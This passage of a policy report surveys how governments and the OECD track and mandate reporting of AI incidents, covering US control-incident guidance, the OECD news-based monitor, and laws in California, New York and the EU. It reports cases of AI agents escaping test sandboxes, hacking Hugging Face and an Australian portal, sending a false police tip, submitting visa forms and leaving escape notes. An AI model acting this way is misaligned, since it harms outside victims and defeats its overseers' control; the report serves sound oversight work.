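These delays were not unique to Anthropic. OpenAI had been similarly slow over its agents' breach of an Australian government portal:

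| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When the affected government body knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa applications (Anthropic) | May and August 2026 | By October | By October |
| False tip to Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | July 2026 | Late September | Early October |
| Breach of Australian portal (OpenAI) | June 2026 | August | 10 September, according to the prime minister |

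In the Philadelphia case, nearly all of the delay came before Anthropic knew anything was wrong. A rule requiring companies to report incidents as soon as they discover them might have saved a week or so. To tell the police in July, Anthropic would have had to check its model's actions much sooner. OpenAI took longer both to discover its incident and then to notify Australia, so a reporting deadline would have helped more there.

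The affected organisations can't always detect these incidents themselves. Hugging Face detected the hack of its systems before OpenAI did, but the Philadelphia police presumably had no way to tell a model's false tip from any other. As models get better at passing for members of the public, more incidents may be this hard to recognise, and only the developer's records will show what happened.

The task force responded within days, telling developers that they must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly repair any harm. Its leaders added that they would not tolerate "inadequate corrective action", Stan reported. No federal rule required developers to comply, though California already had its own reporting law.

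This was a tough message to send just after a company had come forward voluntarily. Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the police tip alongside several other unintended actions by its models, which suggests that it had searched its past tests for problems. The police then criticised it, and the White House issued a public warning. Another company might conclude that it is safer to search its own tests less thoroughly.

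Anthropic may also have had unusually strong reasons to be open. By late October it had filed to go public, and investors would be angry to discover an incident it hadn't disclosed. Its disclosures are good evidence that such incidents happen, but they don't show that a company with no plans to go public would be as open under a voluntary system.

### What counts as a control incident

On 16 October, the day after the task force's meeting, NIST, the NSA and CISA published guidance on incidents that happen while companies train and test AI agents. It contains the US government's first detailed definition of what the Anthropic models had done.

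NIST was already working on the subject before the summer's hacks, as the AI Action Plan of July 2025 required. At a NIST workshop on 14 May 2026, Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, proposed dividing AI incidents into two categories. "AI cybersecurity incidents" are attacks on an AI system, such as stealing a model or tampering with its training data. "AI-induced incidents" occur when the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm. Their examples included a government using a commercial model to run cyberattacks and a chatbot encouraging a user's delusions.

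The October guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), deals with a narrower kind of event, the control incident, in which one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set. Those limits may define the task or keep humans in charge. They can also be implicit, so the episode can count even if Anthropic never told its model "do not submit real visa applications".

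A control incident does not have to hurt anyone outside the company. If an agent breaks out of its test environment and the company's staff catch it on the internal network, that can be a control incident even if it damaged nothing. May's working definition of an AI-induced incident required harm, so it would have excluded this case. The October definition is more useful for learning because it includes failures that a company caught in time.

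An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page, and the agent obeys them. The agencies do not treat the agent's response as the primary cause of a control incident. They also generally exclude jailbreaks, because there too someone is deliberately trying to make the model misbehave.

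The distinction is sensible because a company would fix the two problems differently, but it may be hard to apply on the first day. If an agent sends money to a stranger, its developer might need weeks to work out whether it malfunctioned or followed hidden instructions. A company that wants to delay a report could say it is still investigating the cause.

The agencies also distinguish control incidents, in which an AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or the information on it is the target. The Hugging Face hack was both. The false police tip was probably only a control incident, since the model did not need to break into anything to send it. The agencies' examples of control incidents include unauthorised communications with outsiders, unauthorised payments and the misuse of physical machinery.

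The vaguest word in the definition is "significant". Anthropic could have argued that 20 incomplete forms, none of which the State Department processed, were not significant. The agencies have left a common severity score for later and want each company to set its own criteria until there is one. Two companies could reasonably treat the same event differently, which would make their reports hard to compare.

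The agencies define a control near-miss as an occurrence that did not result in a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". An OpenAI agent reportedly left escape notes, which would probably qualify as a near-miss unless writing them was already a control incident.

The NSA blurred the definition somewhat four days later in a press release that described control incidents as "significant actions with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". The guidance itself is clear that an escape inside a company's own network can count. But the press release could easily mislead busy people, who often read only the summary, into thinking that such an escape did not count, and so they would report less.

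### Whom to tell

Three of the ten practices in the guidance concern reporting. Companies should coordinate with the parties an incident affects, notify the government and share information publicly. They should also prepare for incidents by deciding how to score their severity, practising reports in drills, and opening a channel through which outsiders can contact them. This channel would help a victim such as Hugging Face, which might notice an attack before the developer does.

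The agencies also want companies to preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did and find the root cause. Hoefer points out that this involves much more than emailing the federal government. The guidance is voluntary and meant mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents with little human supervision, though the NSA "strongly" encourages everyone who uses AI to adopt it.

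Companies can share information about control incidents and near-misses with NIST, the NSA and CISA. Michael is building the task force's own reporting system, which is supposed to cover breaches, hacks and jailbreaks as well. Companies could therefore report an agent's unprompted escape to all three agencies and the task force, but a jailbreak would belong in Michael's system because it falls largely outside the October guidance.

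In an emergency, this could leave a company unsure whom to call first. Michael could build a single point of contact, like the National Response Center, if the other three agencies agreed to use it.

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (IR 8621, 2026) collects the views of participants at the May workshop on current practice and gaps in preparedness. NIST says more than 400 people from government, industry and universities took part. The report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. NIST plans to update its general guide to cybersecurity incidents and look into new resources for model developers. It also listed evidence collection, information sharing, and the division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users as areas for more work.

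The division of responsibility is probably the most important of these for reporting. Suppose a bank runs an agent built on another company's model, and the agent starts making payments that nobody authorised. The bank would see the payments, but only the developer could tell whether the same thing was happening to the developer's other customers. Each might assume that the other would report it. The October guidance is clearest when one company both builds and tests the agent, as in the Anthropic cases, so it leaves largely open who should report in a case like this.

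On 3 December, Parnes (2026) argued in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims exposed. Its list of reporting practices does put affected parties ahead of the government, but the practices are voluntary and give victims no right to hear from the developer. The Philadelphia police could have waited even longer if Anthropic had chosen to say nothing.

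### Candour and liability

Hoefer thinks a good collection of reports could let testers check new models for behaviour that has already caused trouble, show insurers which safeguards work, and help officials tell a new kind of failure from one that cybersecurity teams already know how to handle. Reports of near-misses would be especially useful because they show which failures keep almost happening.

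Most of these benefits depend on the reports reaching people outside the government. An early warning that stays within the Pentagon might help officials prepare for an attack, but it would not help an insurer or a rival developer whose model has the same flaw. NASA publishes de-identified aviation reports for this reason. The three agencies encourage companies to publish information themselves, so each company decides what the public learns.

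Hoefer also says the main obstacle is that the information other developers need from a candid report would also be wanted by a prosecutor or somebody suing the company. Such a report may reveal what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer cites GovAI, an AI governance think tank, which recommends that reporting systems cover near-misses and encourage early, honest reports.

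The task force has mostly tried to encourage reporting by warning companies not to report late. This might work for incidents that will become public anyway, because a company gains little by hiding them. It is less likely to work for near-misses inside a company, which the government may never hear about unless the company reports them. A promise to limit how officials use the reports would give companies a better reason to disclose near-misses, though Congress would probably have to act to protect companies from private lawsuits as well.

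### An industry body to police itself

Nguyen thinks voluntary arrangements can succeed, but expects the companies to take the next step. He predicted in October that Clayton would give the six signers "an implicit green light" to set up a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that makes rules for its own members. The organisation would write safety specifications and standards for responding to incidents. The task force would offer voluntary guidance and consider whether the government needed new legal powers over the organisation.

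The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American stockbrokers and which Clayton oversaw when he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission. Nguyen attributes FINRA's legitimacy to its thousands of members and to an independent board that includes directors who represent the public. An AI body with six members would initially have neither a large membership nor such a board.

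Nguyen warns that nobody will trust these companies if they define safety, choose what to measure and judge the results themselves. He expects that, if left alone, they would concentrate on whether AI can develop itself, how much it can help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, and how controllable it is. Intelligence officials would also want to know whether a model can work out classified information, while public interest groups would worry about leaks of personal data.

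Nguyen suggests that a national laboratory, such as Sandia, bring the government's security concerns to the industry body. Banks and healthcare companies that use frontier AI would join as a separate class of member, alongside government laboratories and public interest groups. If the AI companies rejected these members' advice, the members could complain publicly or go to an overseer chosen by the task force. Nguyen would also give allies a forum, naming Britain's AI Security Institute as an example. The task force and the industry would agree on how to notify the government of major incidents.

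These are good ways to find out what people are worried about, but they would do less to make a company change its plans, because the outside members would only advise. Much would depend on the overseer, and the task force has no power of its own to give that person.

The comparison with FINRA also leaves out the main reason stockbrokers obey it. FINRA can fine its members and bar people from the industry, and federal law requires most brokerage firms to belong. An AI company, by contrast, could leave a voluntary body whenever its rules became expensive, or stay out from the start, as Microsoft and Amazon did with the accord.

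## The OECD's monitoring of AI incidents

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a public website, uses software to find AI incidents and hazards in the world's news. In early December 2026 it listed about 19,660 of them. Because the monitor relies on journalists' reports, the OECD doesn't have to wait for companies to come forward, unlike the American agencies that published guidance in October.

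### How a news story becomes an entry

On 5 December 2026 the monitor added a case from South Korea, where a school student had reportedly used a hidden camera and AI to cheat in exams. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps that lead to an entry like this:

1. Event Registry, a news-tracking service, processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The OECD takes the events that involve AI, about 1,000 a day.
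2. A small language model reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem irrelevant. A larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The models then classify each article separately. If most of the articles point to a different label, the event takes that label.
4. Another model uses articles from three news outlets to write a title and summary, and fills in details such as the country and the type of harm.
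5. Software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.
6. If it doesn't, the site gains a new entry, with an AI-written explanation of its label.

The system runs daily and covers events from one to four days earlier. Later articles about the same event are likely to become a separate entry, so a lawsuit or an official inquiry can add to the incident count when nothing new has gone wrong. The OECD does not check whether the news reports are accurate, and asks people not to present the entries as its official views.

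*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) gives OECD totals of 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards for spring 2026. The AI Incident Database, whose editors review each case, had 1,460 incidents. The OECD's total has since grown by about 5,100, or very roughly 700 a month. The average in 2025 was about 330 a month, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*.

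The OECD has also changed its methods, which may account for some of the apparent doubling. It switched to its current approach in November 2024 and began relabelling older entries. The explanations on its site now also include categories, such as "beneficial use", that are missing from its description of the method.

The OECD describes an "exponential increase" in incidents on its *AI Incidents* page, but notes on the monitor's home page that they have fallen as a share of all AI news. Both can be true if other AI news has grown faster. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) uses shares of coverage for this reason. It sorts the reports into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and finds that some are gaining attention, some are losing it and others draw it intermittently. In the AI Incident Database, reports of people using AI maliciously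 rose eightfold after 2022, according to TIME, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025.

### What counts as an incident or a hazard

Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to:

- injury or harm to people's health, including their mental health;
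- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; or
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

A serious incident involves a death or serious harm of one of these kinds, though disruption to infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible. A hazard is an event or circumstance, including a near-miss, that "could plausibly lead to" an incident. Under these definitions, a control incident that a company contained on its own network would normally count only as a hazard.

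The hazard category is very broad because its definition includes the word "circumstance". Of the 20 newest entries on 5 December, 12 were hazards, including Samsung's plan to unveil a humanoid robot and warnings about AI from the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, Bill Gates and an investor in Anthropic. Such warnings are weak evidence that the dangers they describe have grown.

### A standard form for reports

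National authorities will find it hard to compare incidents if each of them asks different questions. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, offer a standard form. They gathered 88 possible fields from four existing systems, including the AI Incident Database and an OECD portal for product recalls, and kept 29. Only seven are compulsory:

| Subject | Required | Optional |
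|---|---|---|
| The event | Title; description; how the AI system was involved; who is reporting; supporting material | Date; country; name and version of the system; developer or deployer |
| Harm | Severity; type | Amount; whether somebody misused the system |
| People | None | Who was affected; effects on human rights; relevant OECD principles |
| Setting | None | Industry; business function; critical infrastructure; breadth of deployment |
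| Technology | None | Role of training data; role of the model; usage rights; interaction between systems; task; level of autonomy |
| Response | None | Action taken; steps to reproduce the incident; anything else |

Surprisingly, the date and the name of the system are optional on the form. Members of the public may not know which model they were using, so requiring its name could discourage them from reporting. But without these details, officials would struggle to match a report to others about the same fault. Countries that use the form can make more fields compulsory.

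The form is meant for governments and anyone else who collects reports. The OECD encourages national authorities to test it, but it is unclear whether any have adopted it. Its most visible use so far is in the monitor, where models fill in some of the fields from news articles. In September 2025 the OECD was still developing a way for people to submit reports directly. It also planned to add court rulings and regulators' decisions, which would make the monitor less dependent on the press.

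### What the news leaves out

In an analysis of incident journalism, the AI Incident Database points out that news outlets have political biases and conflicts of interest, and that they choose stories that will interest their readers. Mengesha and colleagues write that news-based collections contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or widespread harms. The OECD's monitor does pick up stories from many countries, and its newest entries included cases from Hungary, Vietnam and Brazil. Local coverage is especially useful for tracking scams because they often imitate someone or something trusted locally, as the AI Incident Database (2026) notes.

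A single big story can also account for many of the monitor's new entries. Six of the 20 newest entries on 5 December were at least partly about fears that AI could break encryption, and two of those seemed to describe the same fall in the price of Bitcoin. None of the six reported that anyone had used AI to break into anything this way.

Entries also vary greatly in scale. One covers an estimate that AI-assisted fraud and similar crimes cost Brazil up to 57.8 billion reais a year, while another covers the case of the South Korean student.

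The models also make mistakes. In Taiwan, bank staff and police stopped an 81-year-old man from sending money to a scammer who had used AI-generated photographs. The monitor labels the case an incident, even though its explanation describes the harm as "narrowly averted" and the OECD's own definitions classify a near-miss as a hazard.

The monitor's biggest gap is incidents inside AI companies. On 4 December it added an entry about OpenAI and Anthropic agents that had escaped from tests and hacked other organisations. The entry came months after the Hugging Face hack and was prompted by news that the European Commission was preparing to investigate. If a company detects an escape and doesn't disclose it, the monitor will miss it unless somebody leaks it.

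Companies also miss incidents. Gomez and Machado's *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* describes state-run influence campaigns that journalists and intelligence agencies found but that produced no signal in any developer's systems.

### Why a count is not a rate

More reports can mean that people are using AI more, that it does more harm each time they use it, or that journalists are covering more of the harm. The number of reports is roughly the product of these three things:

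reports = uses × harmful events per use × share of harmful events that reach the news

Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a chatbot has 10 million conversations in its first year and the press reports 40 cases of harm. That is four reports per million conversations. In the second year there are 80 reports. What happened to the rate depends on how much people used the chatbot:

| Conversations in the second year | Reports per million | Change in the rate |
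|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 8 | Doubled |
| 20 million | 4 | None |
| 40 million | 2 | Halved |

If there were 400 harmful events in each year, and the press covered 10% of them in the first year and 20% in the second, the number of reports would double from 40 to 80. But if conversations rose from 10 million to 40 million over the same period, harmful events would fall from 40 to 10 per million conversations.

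The OECD's monitor provides only the number of reports. NASA's aviation reports have a similar weakness, because people choose whether to send them. The OECD's standard form would not solve this, because its most relevant field, breadth of deployment, is optional and offers only rough categories such as "pilot project" and "widespread deployment".

### Methods from public health

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests on AI some of the methods health officials use to track diseases with incomplete data. It starts with self-driving cars because California requires companies testing them to report collisions within ten days and miles driven each year. These reports are better than news-based data and can be used to check it.

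The news-based data matched company reports poorly. From January 2019 to February 2025, the AI Incident Database had no incidents in more than half of the months and at most four in any month, while companies reported up to 22 collisions a month. The correlation between the two was only 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect match. Abraham and colleagues also used each source to sort the months into six phases, ranging from no known cases, through rapid growth, to rare and well controlled. The two sources agreed on the phase 15.3% of the time, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. The OECD's monitor was not part of this test, but it also relies on news, so its trends deserve similar caution.

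Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents was roughly flat, but based on the mileage data, the rate per mile seemed to fall as the cars drove further. The fall was not statistically significant.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should decide which phase a problem is in, with statistics as one input. To show how, they read the news reports and picked out three turning points: the self-driving company Waymo's arrival in California, its rival Cruise's expansion, and Cruise's later withdrawal. Because these events are well known and the researchers did the exercise themselves, it is weak evidence that an independent panel could do the same for a less familiar technology.

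Nobody records deepfake use the way miles driven are recorded for cars, so Abraham and colleagues used the number of programmers who had bookmarked eight popular deepfake tools on GitHub. After adjusting for this and for media attention, they estimated that the risk jumped in March 2022, about a year before reported incidents surged. But bookmarks are a poor guide to how many deepfakes people make, which makes the March 2022 date less certain.

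Mengesha and colleagues propose something simpler. An analyst starts with a narrow question about who is at risk, what exposes them, what counts as harm and over what period. The analyst then estimates use and harm separately and chooses a label:

- escalating, if harm per use is rising and use is steady or rising;
- mitigating, if use is rising but harm per use is not;
- concentrating, if use is falling but harm per use is not;
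- receding, if harm per use is falling and use is not rising; or
- unclassifiable, if the evidence is too weak.

Mengesha and colleagues tried this on Americans who turn to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They estimate that there were about 4 million such conversations in 2024, and that the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 2.4 million of them. For 2025, their estimates are about 12 million and 4 million. The share of conversations that went badly fell from 60% to about a third, so the trend counts as "mitigating" even though the number that went badly rose by 1.6 million. They gave that label a probability of only 59%. Their estimates are rough, partly because they apply OpenAI's figures to every company's chatbots.

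The same exercise shows how misleading the OECD's raw totals can be. A search of the monitor found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and articles about the problem in general, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

They could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers don't announce their failed attempts. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, a review from July 2026, likewise says the analysis of AI incidents is "nascent" and needs common categories and reporting systems.

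### When to tell other governments

Most AI incidents do not need an international response. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for identifying those that do. An official would work through the criteria in order, then escalate the incident, alert other countries or take no international action.

The official first checks that AI was a cause and that no exclusion applies, such as the one for military systems. Three kinds of event then call for immediate escalation, even if nobody has been hurt: an AI system helping someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model's weights, and a developer losing control of its system. The precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report any case of smallpox.

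For other incidents, the official looks for earlier ones with the same root cause and assesses them together. The remaining criteria cover the type and severity of harm, whether containing it requires several countries, and whether permanent damage in one country would affect others. A near-miss can justify an alert if it reveals a weakness that other developers or countries may share.

Gomez and colleagues tested the criteria on ten cases, escalating five, issuing alerts for two and discarding three. One of Grok's sexualised images of real people would not have met the threshold alone, but the images met it as a group because Grok was producing about 6,700 an hour at its peak. The researchers discarded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. The test is a useful check that the criteria can be applied, but the people who designed the criteria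 also chose and judged the cases.

Some harms, such as emotional dependence on chatbots, have no clear beginning or end. Gomez and colleagues suggest agreeing on a normal level for these harms and escalating when the rate changes unusually, as banks do with fraud losses.

OpenAI's breach of the Australian government portal would probably have counted as a loss of control. Under these criteria, other governments should have heard about it in August, when OpenAI learned of it. But the criteria are of little use until someone who knows the facts applies them. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually learn the facts first and have the least incentive to report them.

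### What the OECD can do about a pattern

If the monitor shows a worrying pattern, the OECD can publish an analysis, bring governments and companies together, or propose common standards. It is well connected for this work, and officials from the European Commission and NIST have helped chair its expert group on AI incidents. In November 2025, the OECD and the think tank The Future Society held a workshop on incidents that fed into a London meeting of more than 140 people, according to The Future Society (2026). The OECD has also persuaded 20 organisations to describe their safety practices under a voluntary scheme, which is different from reporting incidents.

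Formal OECD papers take time. Government delegates began discussing the standard reporting form in June 2024 and approved it that December, and the final document is dated March 2025. That pace is fast enough for a slow trend, but too slow for an AI agent that is attacking computers in several countries. It is also unclear whether any government has changed a policy because of something it saw in the monitor.

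The OECD's product recall portal may be a better model for sharing reports of AI incidents. It collects official notices from 47 jurisdictions, so it doesn't depend on news coverage. A similar portal for AI would work only if national authorities had reports to share. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found laws requiring AI-specific incident reports only in the European Union, California and, from 2027, New York.

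## Compulsory incident reports in California and the European Union

Incidents that stay inside AI companies rarely reach the news, so the OECD's monitor mostly misses them. California and the European Union have tried to uncover them with laws that require reports, usually with a deadline and a penalty for failing to report.

California's incident reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which deals mainly with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, and the state attorney general seeks any penalty. In the European Union, reports about the most capable general-purpose models go to the AI Office. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which can fine the company that sent the report.

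### What a California developer must report

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report incidents. Those with at least $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

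The law lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", which *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* sets out:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury; or
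- a frontier model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour.

A risk is "catastrophic" if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. Deception is therefore the only item on the list that can cover an event that caused no harm. While the bill was under debate, legislators restricted some categories to actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis.

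A developer must report an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The report can be very short. The statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer does not have to explain the cause or say whether it has fixed the problem, whereas the voluntary federal guidance of October 2026 recommends that companies reconstruct what their agents did and find the root cause.

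Large developers must also send Cal OES regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Members of the public can report incidents through the same portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, so a victim such as Hugging Face can alert the state before the developer notices the incident.

The California Legislature exempted incident reports and risk summaries from the state's public records law. CalMatters (2025) noted that this limits what the public can see. Cal OES may share incident reports with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, without a barrier like the one between NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration.

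From 2027, Cal OES must also publish a yearly summary of anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. Because there are so few frontier developers, it may struggle to make the summary useful to other companies without revealing whose model was involved.

California's attorney general can ask a court to impose a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only on large developers. A smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law but doesn't risk this penalty.

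### What Cal OES has received

Cal OES does not appear to have published how many reports it received in 2026. The best public evidence of how the law worked in its first year concerns an incident that Cal OES decided did not have to be reported.

That incident was the hack of Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article for the news site Mission Local, reported the state's position that the hack fell below SB 53's threshold. The article attributed this view to Jonathan Snow, who runs the office's homeland security division. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* had reached the same conclusion the week OpenAI disclosed the hack.

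According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the intrusion lasted several days, involved thousands of actions and spread to accounts on several other online services. But nobody is known to have been hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the category for deception could apply.

LawAI, a legal research organisation, considered it possible but far from clear that the hack met that definition. Exploiting a software flaw is not obviously deception. The law also exempts evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was running an evaluation at the time, although it was designed to test hacking. Someone would also have to show that the episode materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

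Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later, and none of these cases triggered the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. But the office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether the law had required a report of any incident that year (Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?*, 2026).

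The disagreement matters because the developer decides first whether an event qualifies. If its lawyers decide it doesn't, Cal OES may have nothing to review.

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, learned more by investigating. On 16 November 2026 he sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI officials told his office they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Bonta also alleges that OpenAI ignored obvious signs in the weeks before the hack that its agents had escaped. He wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation and the return of money that people and organisations lost.

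These are allegations from one side, and the figure of 80 does not measure how serious the incidents were. OpenAI responded that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected. But Mission Local found that the independent investigators had agreed not to examine whether OpenAI acted appropriately given what it knew and when.

Even so, if the figure is roughly right, the state learned of far more incidents through an ordinary investigation than the public knew about, including some that SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had warned in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law gives officials no systematic way to check compliance. The group expected enforcement to depend on news stories, whistleblowers and the attorney general's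 suspicions.

### New York's shorter deadline

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. An early version covered only incidents that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did $1 billion in damage. The final version uses California's definition of a critical safety incident, so it probably would not have required a report of the Hugging Face hack either.

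New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, will also have an oversight office for AI developers. This is closer to the European approach of sending reports to a regulator.

Rules for frontier AI commonly include whistleblower protections, but RAISE has none, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. This omission is significant if ARI is right about how officials learn that a company has broken the rules. An engineer who knows about an unreported incident in New York would have to rely on other laws for protection.

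### Two reporting duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models and for AI systems that companies put to particular uses. Article 55 covers general-purpose models that could pose "systemic risk", roughly those built by frontier developers. Their developers must track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

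METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, explains that these duties generally cover models that companies deploy or intend to deploy in the EU and that were trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The AI Office can also exempt a model above the EU threshold or include one below it. If a developer built a dangerous model with much less computing, it could fall outside SB 53, but the AI Office could still apply the European rules.

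The Act does not define "without undue delay" in days, but a code of practice from July 2025 does. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the Act, and those that refuse, such as Meta, must show this in another way.

Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Their providers report serious incidents to national authorities. The deadlines are similar:

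| What happened | General-purpose models, under the code | High-risk systems, under Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days | 15 days |

Under the code, these deadlines apply only to the first report. The developer then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's survey. Staged reporting suits AI incidents because a company may know within days that an agent has attacked someone but need weeks to find out why. California has no comparable timetable for follow-up reports.

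The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident is broader than California's in some ways. It includes serious harm to one person's health, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. But it requires that such harm or a breach has already occurred. If a model deceived its developer and the developer discovered the deception before it caused harm, California's law might require a report when the EU's would not.

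The Hugging Face hack probably fell under the code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI had signed the code, and one of the models involved was already available to the public. OpenAI could have disputed this, since the Act's own definition does not mention cyberattacks. It is unclear whether OpenAI sent the AI Office a report. Helen Toner commented that no existing policy on frontier models would have made anyone tell the government. Her comment therefore fits the United States better than Europe.

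### What the 2026 amendments changed

The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under a new Article 75(1a), some providers now send serious-incident reports directly to the AI Office instead of through member states, but the deadlines are unchanged, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026).

The Commission's original November 2025 proposal would have put the AI Office in charge of most systems that run on their developer's own general-purpose model. ChatGPT is an example, since OpenAI makes the chatbot and the models behind it. It makes sense for one office to handle both the system and its model, because if a failure in the model caused harm in several countries, officials in each might otherwise receive a separate report and take longer to spot the common cause.

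The same paper argues that officials cannot enforce a reporting duty in practice if it lacks any of four elements, which its discussion suggests are a clear trigger, a deadline, a named recipient and a penalty. California's reporting duty formally has all four, but its trigger is so narrow that the other three had no effect in the best-known case of 2026.

### What the AI Office can do with a report

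The AI Office can demand documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model. If these are insufficient, it can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can require the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market.

The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules on general-purpose models, giving false answers, refusing access for testing or ignoring an order. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. California's cap is $1 million per violation, which is unlikely to worry a company of that size unless officials find many violations.

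These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the reporting duty and shortly after the Hugging Face hack. In early December, news outlets reported that the Commission was preparing to investigate incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic agents had escaped from tests. The Commission does not appear to have fined a frontier developer under these powers in their first four months.

That is too little time to judge whether the system works. The AI Office may also have requested information or received incident reports without saying so. As in California, outsiders cannot tell whether an absence of public cases means that companies are behaving well, that they are not reporting, or that officials are handling reports privately.

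### The AI Board and the scientific panel

The AI Act also created two bodies that fit this report's definition of a coordinating body. One is the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which has one representative from each EU country. It helps national authorities apply the Act consistently and advises them and the Commission, but it cannot give companies orders.

The scientific panel, a group of independent experts, can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. It can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer that the panel needs for its work. The Commission decides whether to act in both cases. It is unclear whether the panel has sent any alerts.

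An alert from the panel should carry more weight than a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, because it goes to the AI Office, which can investigate the company and seek a fine. NASA is in a similar position when it warns the Federal Aviation Administration about a hazard. But the panel cannot require the AI Office to agree with it. If the office ignored an alert for political reasons, the experts could only rely on persuasion.

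The panel is also supposed to be independent of AI developers, which could leave it short of first-hand knowledge. Reports to the AI Office could help fill that gap if the office shared enough of them with the panel.

### Near-misses and early reports

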